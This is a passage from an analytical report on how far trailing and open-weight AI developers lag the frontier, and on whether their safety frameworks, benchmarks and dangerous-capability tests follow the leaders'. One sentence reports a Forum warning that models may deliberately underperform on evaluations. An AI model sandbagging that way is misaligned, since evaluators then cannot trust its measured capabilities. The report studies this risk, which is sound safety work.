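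| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

These figures show no clear trend. Epoch's two estimates show the lag growing slightly and AISI's show it shrinking, but Epoch and AISI measured different abilities. Raschka's estimate of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the shortest in the table, yet Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, appeared less than a month later with a lag of almost six months.

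### Public tests and private ones

In DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them because V4 Pro did badly on them.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Access to tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
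|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Public | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | Public | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | Private | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 46% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Public | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 71% |

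One likely reason for the pattern is contamination. Public benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall answers it could not have worked out. A developer can also train on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark's questions without copying them. Cloutier and colleagues say that model makers can easily raise their scores on public benchmarks this way.

Contamination probably doesn't explain everything in the table. Two of the public benchmarks are so easy for current models that they leave little room for a gap, and V4 Pro did worst on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. That benchmark and PortBench both require long chains of actions, which V4 Pro may be weak at.

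An informal mid-2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found a similar split. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. For each benchmark, the analysts compared when closed and open models first passed a given score. They found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since. Cloutier and colleagues concluded the opposite from mostly public benchmarks.

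The lag estimates from private benchmarks may be too high. OpenAI had access to much of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have helped closed models reach high scores early. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty settings can lower the scores. All three reasoning benchmarks were also private, so the analysis can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of subject matter.

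Still, the private figures seem the better guide to how capable a follower's model is. CAISI downloaded V4 Pro, ran it on its own servers and reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA Diamond score before measuring the eight-month lag, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain that lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the same weakness in that model. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

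If trailing developers tune their models to public benchmarks more than the leaders do, public scores understate how far behind they are. An analyst who uses those scores to adjust for distance will allow too little for trailing developers' lower need to test, and will attribute too much of the remaining difference in testing to ties.

### One model, several lags

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, three months after GPT-5. In CAISI's tests it scored 93.1% on a mathematics contest, slightly ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40.0%, below both GPT-5's 73.5% and the 46.9% scored by Claude Opus 4, which was released in May. Its lag was therefore at most three months on the mathematics contest and more than five months on Cybench.

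Zhipu's GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber than overall. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber to Opus 4.6, which was a little over four months older. Trailing developers are therefore not always further behind in dangerous abilities than in harmless ones. Using the overall lag to estimate the cyber lag would have overstated it for Zhipu and understated it for Moonshot.

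Estimates of a developer's lag can also differ within cyber, depending on the measure. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws. It beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had no lag on that benchmark. But it trailed both on ExploitBench, where the model must build a working attack from a flaw, and Barry's combined index put it half a year behind.

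Measurements of how far a single model trails can vary widely, as they did for Kimi K3, from July 2026. It outscored Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, although they still preferred Fable for their own work. On Raschka's scale it was 95 days behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the latest leading models. When given 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious kind of attack, while the most cyber-capable models did so on about 20. On the 32-step attack "The Last Ones", it averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

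That one success matters for anyone deciding whether to test, because lags are calculated from average scores, while an attacker who can download a model may only need it to work once.

### How hard the tester tries

Elicitation affects lag estimates because testers rarely put equal effort into every model. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to improve their performance. CAISI used a mathematics prompt supplied by Zhipu for GLM-5.2, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Near the top of a scale, a difference of that size can change which older model the trailing model appears to match.

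Safety filters could make the gap look smaller than it is. CAISI tested the leading American models with their system-level safeguards off, so refusals did not make them look weaker. An outside tester with access only to the public versions might find a smaller gap in cyber or biology, because the leader's model would decline some of the tasks.

A fair budget is also hard to define. AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, but a run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus 4.5 run, an attacker could have run V4 Pro about 70 times. Repeated runs wouldn't help with a step that V4 Pro can never do, but they could make up for unreliability, so the lag might be shorter if measured at equal cost.

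### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these estimates use the dates when models became available, but developers have their models earlier. Raschka notes that labs may have reached a given score privately before anyone could measure it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate that Claude Fable 5 was released 114 days after training ended, if Anthropic finished training the underlying Mythos model in mid-February 2026.

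The gap between what two developers have internally is:

internal gap = public lag + leader's wait − follower's wait

If a follower's public release comes five months after the leader's comparable one, and the leader waited four months before releasing while the follower waited one, the internal gap is eight months. The public lag is the right figure for estimating when dangerous abilities will be openly available, but the internal gap better measures how far behind a developer's research is.

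The wait before release causes a subtler problem for comparisons of testing, because testing can be one of the reasons for the wait. Cloutier and colleagues raise the possibility that open models appear to catch up faster because OpenAI and Anthropic spend longer on safety testing than Moonshot and Zhipu do. They reply that long waits are nothing new, which is a fair answer to a question about trends but doesn't help in comparing which developers test.

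Suppose two developers finish equally capable models on the same day, and one releases immediately while the other spends three months testing first. Measured by release date, the developer that tested will appear three months further behind. Distance would be partly a result of testing, so adjusting for it would introduce an error of its own. Using training dates would solve this, but developers seldom publish them. The problem is probably modest where tests take weeks and serious where they delay release by months.

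### Each developer has its own distance

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones track the best open model at the time, whichever developer made it. Meta led the open models in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on Raschka's scale, and Chinese developers later took the lead. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is not open-weight, so no estimate of the open-closed gap covers it. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, so the open model's score does not measure how far OpenAI was from the frontier.

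Epoch's scores and release dates can be used to calculate individual developers' lags in the same way as for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Figures for models released up to July 2025 use the October 2025 version of the index, and those for later models use the May 2026 version.

| Developer | Model | Release | First model at that level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 7 months |
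| xAI | Grok 3 | April 2025 | o1, December 2024 | 4 months |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 8 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | o1, December 2024 | 5 months |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 1 month |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 8 months |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
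| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2 months |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |

These lags are rough, for the reasons above. Grok 3's lag also depends on what counts as its release. xAI announced the model in February 2025 and made it available through an API in April. Counting from o1's announcement to Grok 3's gives a lag of about two and a half months instead of four. Grok 4's one-month lag disappears in the May 2026 version of the index, which places Grok 4 slightly above both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

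The trailing developers in the table are still difficult to treat as a group. In April 2026 Meta was about two months behind and Zhipu about eight. The developers known for testing are also not consistently ahead of the others. Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 had nearly identical scores, 138.3 and 138.0, although Anthropic reported extensive dangerous-capability tests for its model and xAI reported none.

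Some of Anthropic's measured lag comes from how the index scores its models. Epoch's October 2025 score for Opus 4 didn't include extended reasoning, and the index tends to underrate Claude's strength in coding. CAISI found Opus 4 ahead of GPT-5, which came out in August, on SWE-Bench Verified, so Opus 4 was probably not behind in software engineering. But Ho and colleagues scored Opus 4 with extended reasoning, and it still came out just below o1 overall.

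Google DeepMind has also trailed the frontier at times. Mantell and Stewart wrote in October 2026 that Gemini was the closest it had been to the frontier since February. Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1 but behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record to 174 by November.

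A developer's lag can change quickly, so an estimate of it is of little use without a date. An informal analysis of Epoch's index compared each developer's best model with a trend line, with the lag growing between releases. It put Meta 19.5 months behind in February 2026, but only about two months behind after the release of Muse Spark two months later. In the same analysis, Anthropic's lag fell from 7.1 months to 1.2 months in February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

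### The distance that a comparison of testing needs

Judging whether a lower need explains a developer's missing tests requires knowing how far behind the frontier that developer was, in the risk domain the tests concern, when it released the model. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was a little over four months behind on narrow cyber tasks and nearly seven months behind on cyber ranges. CAISI's six-month estimate of the general lag happens to fall between the two. Measuring Meta's cyber lag in 2026 would require a cyber score for Muse Spark, because the open-weight studies exclude that model.

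Lag is easiest to measure in cyber. None of the estimates above measures a lag in helping someone make biological or chemical weapons, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. CAISI's science benchmarks include FrontierScience, which has difficult problems in biology and chemistry. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on it, against 72% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. If biological risk depends mostly on scientific knowledge, DeepSeek was closer to the frontier in science than its general lag of eight months suggests, and had more reason to test. But this is weak evidence, because answering hard science questions is different from helping a novice through months of laboratory work.

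Where only a general lag is available, the analyst should try a range of values, such as four and eight months for a Chinese developer in spring 2026, and see whether the conclusion changes. Random errors in measuring distance make near and trailing developers harder to tell apart, so adjusting for distance removes only part of the effect of lower need, and the rest still looks like an effect of ties.

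## What written policies ask of a developer that is behind

Adjusting for distance makes sense only if being behind gives a developer less reason to test. A few developers have written this into policy, promising checks that take little work at first and full dangerous-capability evaluations once their models improve. But most of them are not the developers that people contrast with Anthropic. DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Alibaba and Mistral had no full published safety framework in July 2026. Anyone who attributes their missing tests to their distance from the frontier is therefore giving a reason that the companies have not put in a policy.

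### Triggers for full testing

METR found that some companies without frontier models had promised intensive testing only once their models approached frontier performance. For example, Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, set its threshold at "50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench", a benchmark of programming problems. Once a model exceeds that score, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations to its policy before it releases the model or develops it much further. If the evaluations aren't ready, it must halt development. METR's December 2025 survey still lists this as Magic's policy.

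METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8% on LiveCodeBench problems from spring 2024. Magic's trigger was therefore close to the level of a leading model in mid-2024, and it stays fixed as the frontier advances. Magic uses the same coding score to decide when to start testing for help with both cyberattacks and biological weapons, but coding ability is a plausible warning sign for the first and a much weaker one for the second.

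Microsoft first runs the models it develops through benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use. It then tests only those "demonstrating frontier capabilities" for dangerous abilities. In Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), that phrase meant a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general ability, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. A model that only equalled the best in the world would therefore not have qualified.

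Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) keeps the phrase but no longer defines it, so outsiders can't tell how far behind a model must be to skip the second stage. The stated purpose is to identify highly capable models "without imposing requirements on less capable models". Microsoft also intends to replace the general benchmarks with more direct tests of dangerous abilities as those tests mature.

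The Korean internet company Naver had the bluntest rule, which set how often to evaluate AI systems for loss of control according to their level. Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) called for evaluating "frontier AI", the most capable systems available now or soon, every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. For the level below, it listed the interval as "Non-existent". Naver handled misuse separately, based on a system's purpose.

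Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) no longer includes that schedule. Naver now assesses services instead of models, based on the area in which a service operates, how widely people use it and how much harm it could do. The new framework doesn't mention loss of control or biochemical weapons, which the old one covered. Naver therefore no longer has a specific policy of testing for catastrophic risks, even if it reaches the frontier.

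G42 has the most careful rule. If a G42 model scores lower on relevant benchmarks than an outside model that is "definitively below the capability threshold", G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. If the benchmarks can't rule out a dangerous ability, G42 must study it in depth. The company's press release dates the framework to February 2025, and G42 credits METR and SaferAI with helping to develop it.

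METR's own template for trailing developers also starts with benchmarks that are easy to run. A developer can stop testing there if its models score below fixed levels on general benchmarks and well below both human experts and older frontier models on biology, cyber and AI research. It loses this exemption if it trains a model specially on chemical or biological data. METR leaves the exact scores blank but suggests the frontier of early 2024 as the reference point.

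These rules treat a developer that never catches up very differently:

| Rule | What starts full testing | Would a developer that stays eight months behind ever reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | A fixed score on a coding benchmark | Yes, eight months after the frontier does |
| Microsoft, 2025 | General performance beyond the frontier | No |
| Microsoft, 2026 | "Frontier capabilities", undefined | Unclear |
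| Naver, 2024 | Being among the most capable systems | Probably not |
| G42 | No longer scoring below a model that others have cleared | Yes |
| METR's template | Fixed scores, such as those of early 2024 | Yes |

If the trigger for full testing moves with the frontier, a developer that stays behind can remain exempt forever, however dangerous its models become. A fixed trigger only delays full testing, by roughly the developer's lag. With METR's suggested date, that delay would already be over for the developers in dispute. By Epoch AI's scores, even Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Medium 3 were past the early-2024 frontier when they came out in spring 2025.

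METR and SaferAI, evaluators from the safety community, helped write the policy, so a developer that tests less when it is behind does not necessarily have weak ties to that community.

Leading developers use screens too. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, called for a comprehensive assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive it. One criterion was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. OpenAI's framework covers new deployments with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold". The leaders' screens are easier to defend because they compare a new model with one the developer has tested itself and knows in detail, while a follower usually has to rely on somebody else's tests.

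Cohere (2025) gives a different reason for its approach, which is that its customers are businesses. It announced its framework with the statement "We are not focused on speculative risks". The framework judges the likelihood and severity of harms "in enterprise contexts", and METR lists no capability thresholds for Cohere. Cohere still pointed to this framework in July 2025, when it decided to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its reason would apply just as well to a frontier model sold to the same businesses, so it is not evidence that being behind reduces testing.

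### Laws that link duties to capability

Developers can sign the EU's code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories run lighter tests throughout a model's life and must complete a full risk assessment at least before putting the model on the market. The code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the code, exempts the developer of such a model from repeating the full assessment every six months and from giving independent evaluators access to the model.

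The comparison has to hold for each risk the developer has identified, so a model that is weak overall but strong in biology would not qualify. The provision spares a developer that is behind some repetition and outside scrutiny, but the developer must still complete the full assessment before release.

Training compute gives lawmakers a simpler way to tie duties to capability. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations in training. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets its threshold at 10^26. Like Magic's trigger, these thresholds stay fixed while the frontier moves, but compute is a cruder measure than a test score. Microsoft used a 10^26 trigger in 2025 but acknowledged that compute correlates imperfectly with performance. A follower that finds a way to train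 with less compute could match last year's frontier models and remain below the threshold.

California's law requires large developers of models above the threshold to publish a framework, comply with it and report the results of their assessments under it. But each developer writes its own framework, so the law doesn't obviously prevent one from adopting a screen like G42's.

### Restraint that depends on competitors

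Leaders also make their policies depend on other companies' models, though for a different purpose. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up, describes two baselines for judging risk. A developer can measure risk against the world as it was on a fixed date, or count only marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what is already available. The fixed baseline is more consistent but could handicap development, depending on what other actors do.

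Meta's first framework set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that only matches what attackers can already get from another company arguably would not meet that threshold. Its successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control to the risks covered. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, since followed by version 3.1 (2026), lets the company treat its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

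Anthropic's change to its pause commitment drew the most specific criticism. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if a model needed stronger security than it had in place. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute called on Anthropic to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by adding conditions about competitors. Its reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

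According to the index, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has its own stance on catastrophic risk. That stance matters less for this finding than for the institute's grades, because anyone can check the finding by comparing the old and new policies.

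These clauses concern pauses and safeguards, and none of them excuses a leader from testing, so the leaders' extra testing is still real. But they do create circular reasoning when followers also reason from marginal risk, as Microsoft does when it considers what a model adds to the open-weight models already available. The follower can argue that its model adds little because the leader's is already out, while the leader can argue that holding back would achieve little because the follower will catch up in a few months. Risk can then keep rising without either company having to regard its own model as the cause.

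### Can a comparison replace a test?

One objection to testing less is that a developer can't know its model is below a threshold without testing it. General capability is an unreliable guide to capability in a particular domain. For example, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was less far behind the frontier in cyber than it was overall.

The reply is that a comparison can stand in for a full test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls this a relative capability assessment. For example, a developer might check whether its new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model that experts have already judged safe enough to release. The reasoning is:

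follower's ability ≤ reference model's ability < threshold

The developer establishes the first part with its own benchmarks and relies on the reference model's tests for the second. The Frontier Model Forum says this is usually enough for models below the frontier.

It also takes far fewer resources. The Forum describes uplift studies as extremely resource-intensive and doubts that developers could run them on every model. If one company has already run a study on a stronger model, another gains little by repeating it on a clearly weaker one.

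Both parts of the reasoning can fail, however. The benchmarks need to cover the same domain as the danger, which is why G42's rule is better than Microsoft's. METR's template suggests suitable tests for biology, including a set of questions about laboratory protocols. GPT-4o scored 57.4% on it, o1-preview 73.1% and human experts 79%. Suppose o1-preview's full tests had shown it to be safely below the threshold. Judging by that benchmark alone, a follower whose model scored 60% could reasonably skip the full tests, but one whose model scored 75% would need them, because the comparison would not show whether its model was safe.

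The two models also need similar elicitation. The scores for GPT-4o and o1-preview use the most common answer across 32 attempts at each question. A follower that gave its own model one attempt would probably make it look weaker than it is, and refusals have the same effect. The Forum also warns that models may underperform on purpose, and that developers implement and score the same benchmark differently. Running both models itself is therefore safer for a follower than copying a competitor's published score.

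If the follower's training data included the benchmark questions, its model will look too strong, but this error is harmless because the developer will only do an unnecessary test. The developer may skip a test it needed if the reference model's training data included the questions, because the follower's model will then look too weak by comparison.

When a reference model is safe only because of its safeguards, the Forum accepts a comparison with it if the follower is similarly capable and will have similar safeguards. An open-weight developer can't promise similar safeguards, because users can remove them. It needs a reference model that would be safe without any, and in biology such models have been becoming outdated since the leaders' precautionary announcements of 2025. If the last leading model that passed without safeguards came out in spring 2025, a follower eight months behind would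 have overtaken it around the end of that year.

From then on, being behind the frontier would not be reassuring. Microsoft's 2025 definition did not allow for this, but G42's rule does, by requiring a reference model that is definitely below it.

Even a well-matched comparison becomes less reliable near a threshold, where a small gain on a benchmark might mean a large gain in danger. It can also miss new kinds of ability. A model that can guide someone through hands-on laboratory work might deserve thorough testing even if its general scores are below the frontier. The comparison also becomes less reliable over time, because people keep finding better ways to prompt models and connect them to tools. If a reference model was safe with the tools of 2024, that is weaker evidence about a similar model that attackers will use with the tools of 2026.

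A screen can therefore reasonably replace expensive tests when the developer compares models in the dangerous domain itself and its own model is clearly weaker than one that passed without safeguards. Neither a general benchmark nor a company's reputation for being behind is enough.

### Developers without a written reason

The Future of Life Institute found no published framework at DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba Cloud in July 2026, and it told Mistral to publish a full one. Moonshot AI was not among the twelve companies with frameworks in METR's December 2025 survey. These developers may have decided privately that their models were too weak to need testing, but they had published no rule to that effect and no commitment to start testing later.

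The institute gives another explanation for the Chinese companies' ratings, which it attributes largely to the rules they operate under. It also criticises the companies for deferring entirely to government guidance. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts, and that businesses using its models can add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral's argument concerns who should be responsible for safety rather than how capable the models are, and it doesn't address malicious users, who would choose to add no controls.

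Meta and xAI have frameworks, but these give only limited support to the argument from distance. Meta promised initial tests for "frontier AI", so a trailing model might not be covered, depending on how Meta applies the term. xAI requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. This measures how often the model refuses, and the limit is the same for weak and strong models. Most published frameworks are weak in any case, with a median score of 18% in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

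A lagging developer's lower need for testing is a better excuse for skipping an uplift study than for skipping a benchmark screen. A few biology and cyber benchmarks cost little to run, and METR's template has developers publish the scores with every release. DeepSeek's technical report on R1 contained no such scores. Being behind might explain why DeepSeek ran no uplift study with human participants, but not why it didn't publish benchmark scores as evidence that its model didn't need one.

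## Evidence that followers take over what leaders have learned

Producing those scores would have taken DeepSeek few resources, partly because other people had already written the questions. A trailing developer seldom has to invent a dangerous-capability evaluation, since leaders, universities and nonprofits publish theirs. It is harder to tell how much of followers' testing comes from what others have learned, because developers' documents show what they tested but rarely where they got the idea.

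### What a follower can inherit

| What passes to the follower | Trace in the follower's documents | What else could leave that trace |
|---|---|---|
| List of risk domains | The leaders' categories, including odd inclusions and omissions | Laws and joint commitments that name the categories |
| Public benchmarks | A named test, often with the leaders' scores alongside | Reading the academic literature directly |
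| Capability thresholds | The same kinds of attacker, weapon and help | Advice from the same outside experts |
| Test methods | Matching settings, software and study designs | Standard practice in the field |
| Results | A comparison with a model that someone else has tested | A private test of the follower's own |

Shared odd details are the best evidence that two developers' tests have a common origin. Scholars infer that one scribe copied another when both manuscripts contain the same mistakes, because two scribes could easily get the same word right independently. Similarly, two developers may have separately thought of testing for cyberattacks, but if both stop the AI after exactly 300 steps, they probably got the test from the same place.

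Of the things followers take from leaders, test results are the hardest to trace, because a developer that skips a test after reading a leader's reassuring report looks the same as one that never thought about the risk.

### Why leaders should meet the dangers first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give an economic reason to expect knowledge about dangers to start with the leaders. They treat a model's performance as a function of the money its developer spends on computing power for training:

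performance = f(investment)

The function f improves over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues name two effects of this progress. The access effect is that poorer developers can reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that the richest developers get a better model for the same money.

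Suppose a dangerous ability appears at a certain level of performance. The biggest spender reaches that level first, a middling company reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the biggest spender has moved on to abilities that nobody else has. This delay gives everyone else time to prepare, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments use that time by requiring leaders to evaluate their models thoroughly and share what they find.

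Followers can learn about a danger from the leader only if the leader notices it. Without rigorous testing, a developer may miss a dangerous ability until its users find it, and followers then get no warning. Some dangers may also appear first outside the leading companies. AlphaFold, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, so a small laboratory with a specialised model could be the first to encounter a biological danger.

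The measured lags suggest that followers get more from leaders than the benefit of cheaper computing. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms halve the computing needed for image recognition every nine months, and that AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years. At those rates, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would match the leader's current model after t months, where

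t/9 + t/24 = log₂10 ≈ 3.3

This gives a lag of about 22 months. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, yet most recent estimates put the best open-weight models less than a year behind. The lag may be shorter because language-model algorithms improve faster than image-recognition algorithms did. Copying would also shorten the lag, and there are clear examples of it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

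Cloutier and colleagues describe the same cycle, in which one company jumps ahead and the others reverse-engineer its advance. Companies that study their rivals this closely have probably seen the safety tests those rivals publish.

### Three benchmarks and who used them

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *CyberGym*, a hacking benchmark, at the University of California, Berkeley, with some funding from the US National Science Foundation. It gives an AI agent the code of a real program and a description of a known flaw. The agent must write an input that crashes the faulty version but not the repaired one. The benchmark has 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects, and the best model in the original tests reproduced 22% of them.

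Wang and colleagues later listed developers that had adopted CyberGym. The earliest model on the list is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Moonshot and Zhipu followed four to five months later, in their February 2026 reports on Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. By AISI's estimates of the cyber lag, the two companies adopted the test at least as fast as open models were catching up in cyber ability. This looks more like copying than a response to their own models becoming dangerous. But anyone could read about CyberGym, and a high score also helps advertise a coding model.

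*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, May 2026) introduced a harder test, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It uses the 41 Chrome flaws on which AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, and divides an attack into 16 measurable capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. Anthropic gave Lee and Brumley access to its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview, which achieved full control on 18 of the flaws. They also tested models from Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, so these companies could read about their own models in the paper that introduced the test.

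Zhipu published an ExploitBench result three months later, in the model card for *GLM-5.3*. It kept the original limit of 300 rounds and ran the model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The card also lists scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3 for comparison. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the same two scores from the AISI and CAISI tests. Zhipu's notes on the benchmark mention running only GLM-5.3, so it probably took the other scores from the two government institutes. Zhipu thus appears to have reused an existing test, a method and some results, but the test came from a university and the results from governments.

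Some benchmarks also reuse tasks from earlier ones. *ExploitGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn flaws into working attacks, takes some of its tasks from CyberGym. Both Zhipu and Anthropic have reported results on it.

A follower that waits too long may adopt a test that is no longer useful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that many of the benchmarks people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to their maximum scores. As a result, they did not show a large difference in the models' ability to build attacks, which ExploitBench and ExploitGym later revealed. On CyberGym, the best scores have risen from 22% to over 80%.

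In biology, developers often use the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Its questions cover laboratory methods and what went wrong in experiments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, includes the test and credits the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk, as a contributor. Five months later, the American start-up Reflection AI used a newer version to test Beam, its first open-weight model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

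| Test | Builder | Early result for a leader | Follower's own report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | UC Berkeley | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, February 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| ExploitBench | Carnegie Mellon and Bugcrowd | Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 3 months |
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Beam, November 2026 | 5 months |

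The virology delay is the least informative, because Reflection had no earlier open-weight model to run the test on. A virology score in a follower's report is better evidence of the safety community's influence than a CyberGym score, because the virology test came from people who work on preventing catastrophes, while a university developed CyberGym with public money.

### A newcomer with borrowed tests

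Reflection's report shows how much a company can adopt from others at once. Reflection tested Beam with several more SecureBio tests, 50 hacking challenges from the security firm Irregular, and Petri, an auditing tool that originated at Anthropic. It also ran an uplift study in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to plan a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, half of them using Beam and half Kimi K3.

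The Beam group scored 0.4 on average and the Kimi group 6.6. But 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for statistical significance.

Reflection adopted the method but changed the baseline from internet access to another company's model, because its framework requires it to assess whether Beam adds to the risk from comparable open-weight models. Beam scored 61% on a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models, while the median expert scored below 31%. Reflection still rated Beam's biological risk "Limited". Four rival models had scored within about a point of Beam on that test, and Beam ranked lower on most of the other tests.

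The other models' results thus gave Reflection a reason for reassurance, though a good one only if those models were safe themselves.

### Frameworks that resemble one another

Published safety frameworks have a lot in common. METR found that all twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the policy. Eleven cover security for model weights, and seven cover elicitation. Eleven include biological or chemical weapons among their risks, and at least ten include cyberattacks.

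Many companies might think of weapons and hacking independently. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon also cover models that automate or accelerate AI research, a less obvious danger to the public. Its inclusion by half the companies is better evidence of a common origin than the inclusion of weapons and hacking.

The biological thresholds also share a structure. OpenAI distinguishes between helping a novice make a known weapon and helping an expert make a new one. Magic, Microsoft and Meta make much the same distinction in different words. Microsoft's "High" level, for instance, covers meaningful help to someone with a science education making a known weapon, or to an expert with a doctorate making a novel one.

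This doesn't prove that followers copied from leaders. Sixteen companies promised to write such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. A follower could have learned the format at the summit, although the first policies were already public by then. METR's counts are also biased towards finding similarity, because METR began its survey in August 2024, when only a few companies had policies, and looked for elements those early policies shared.

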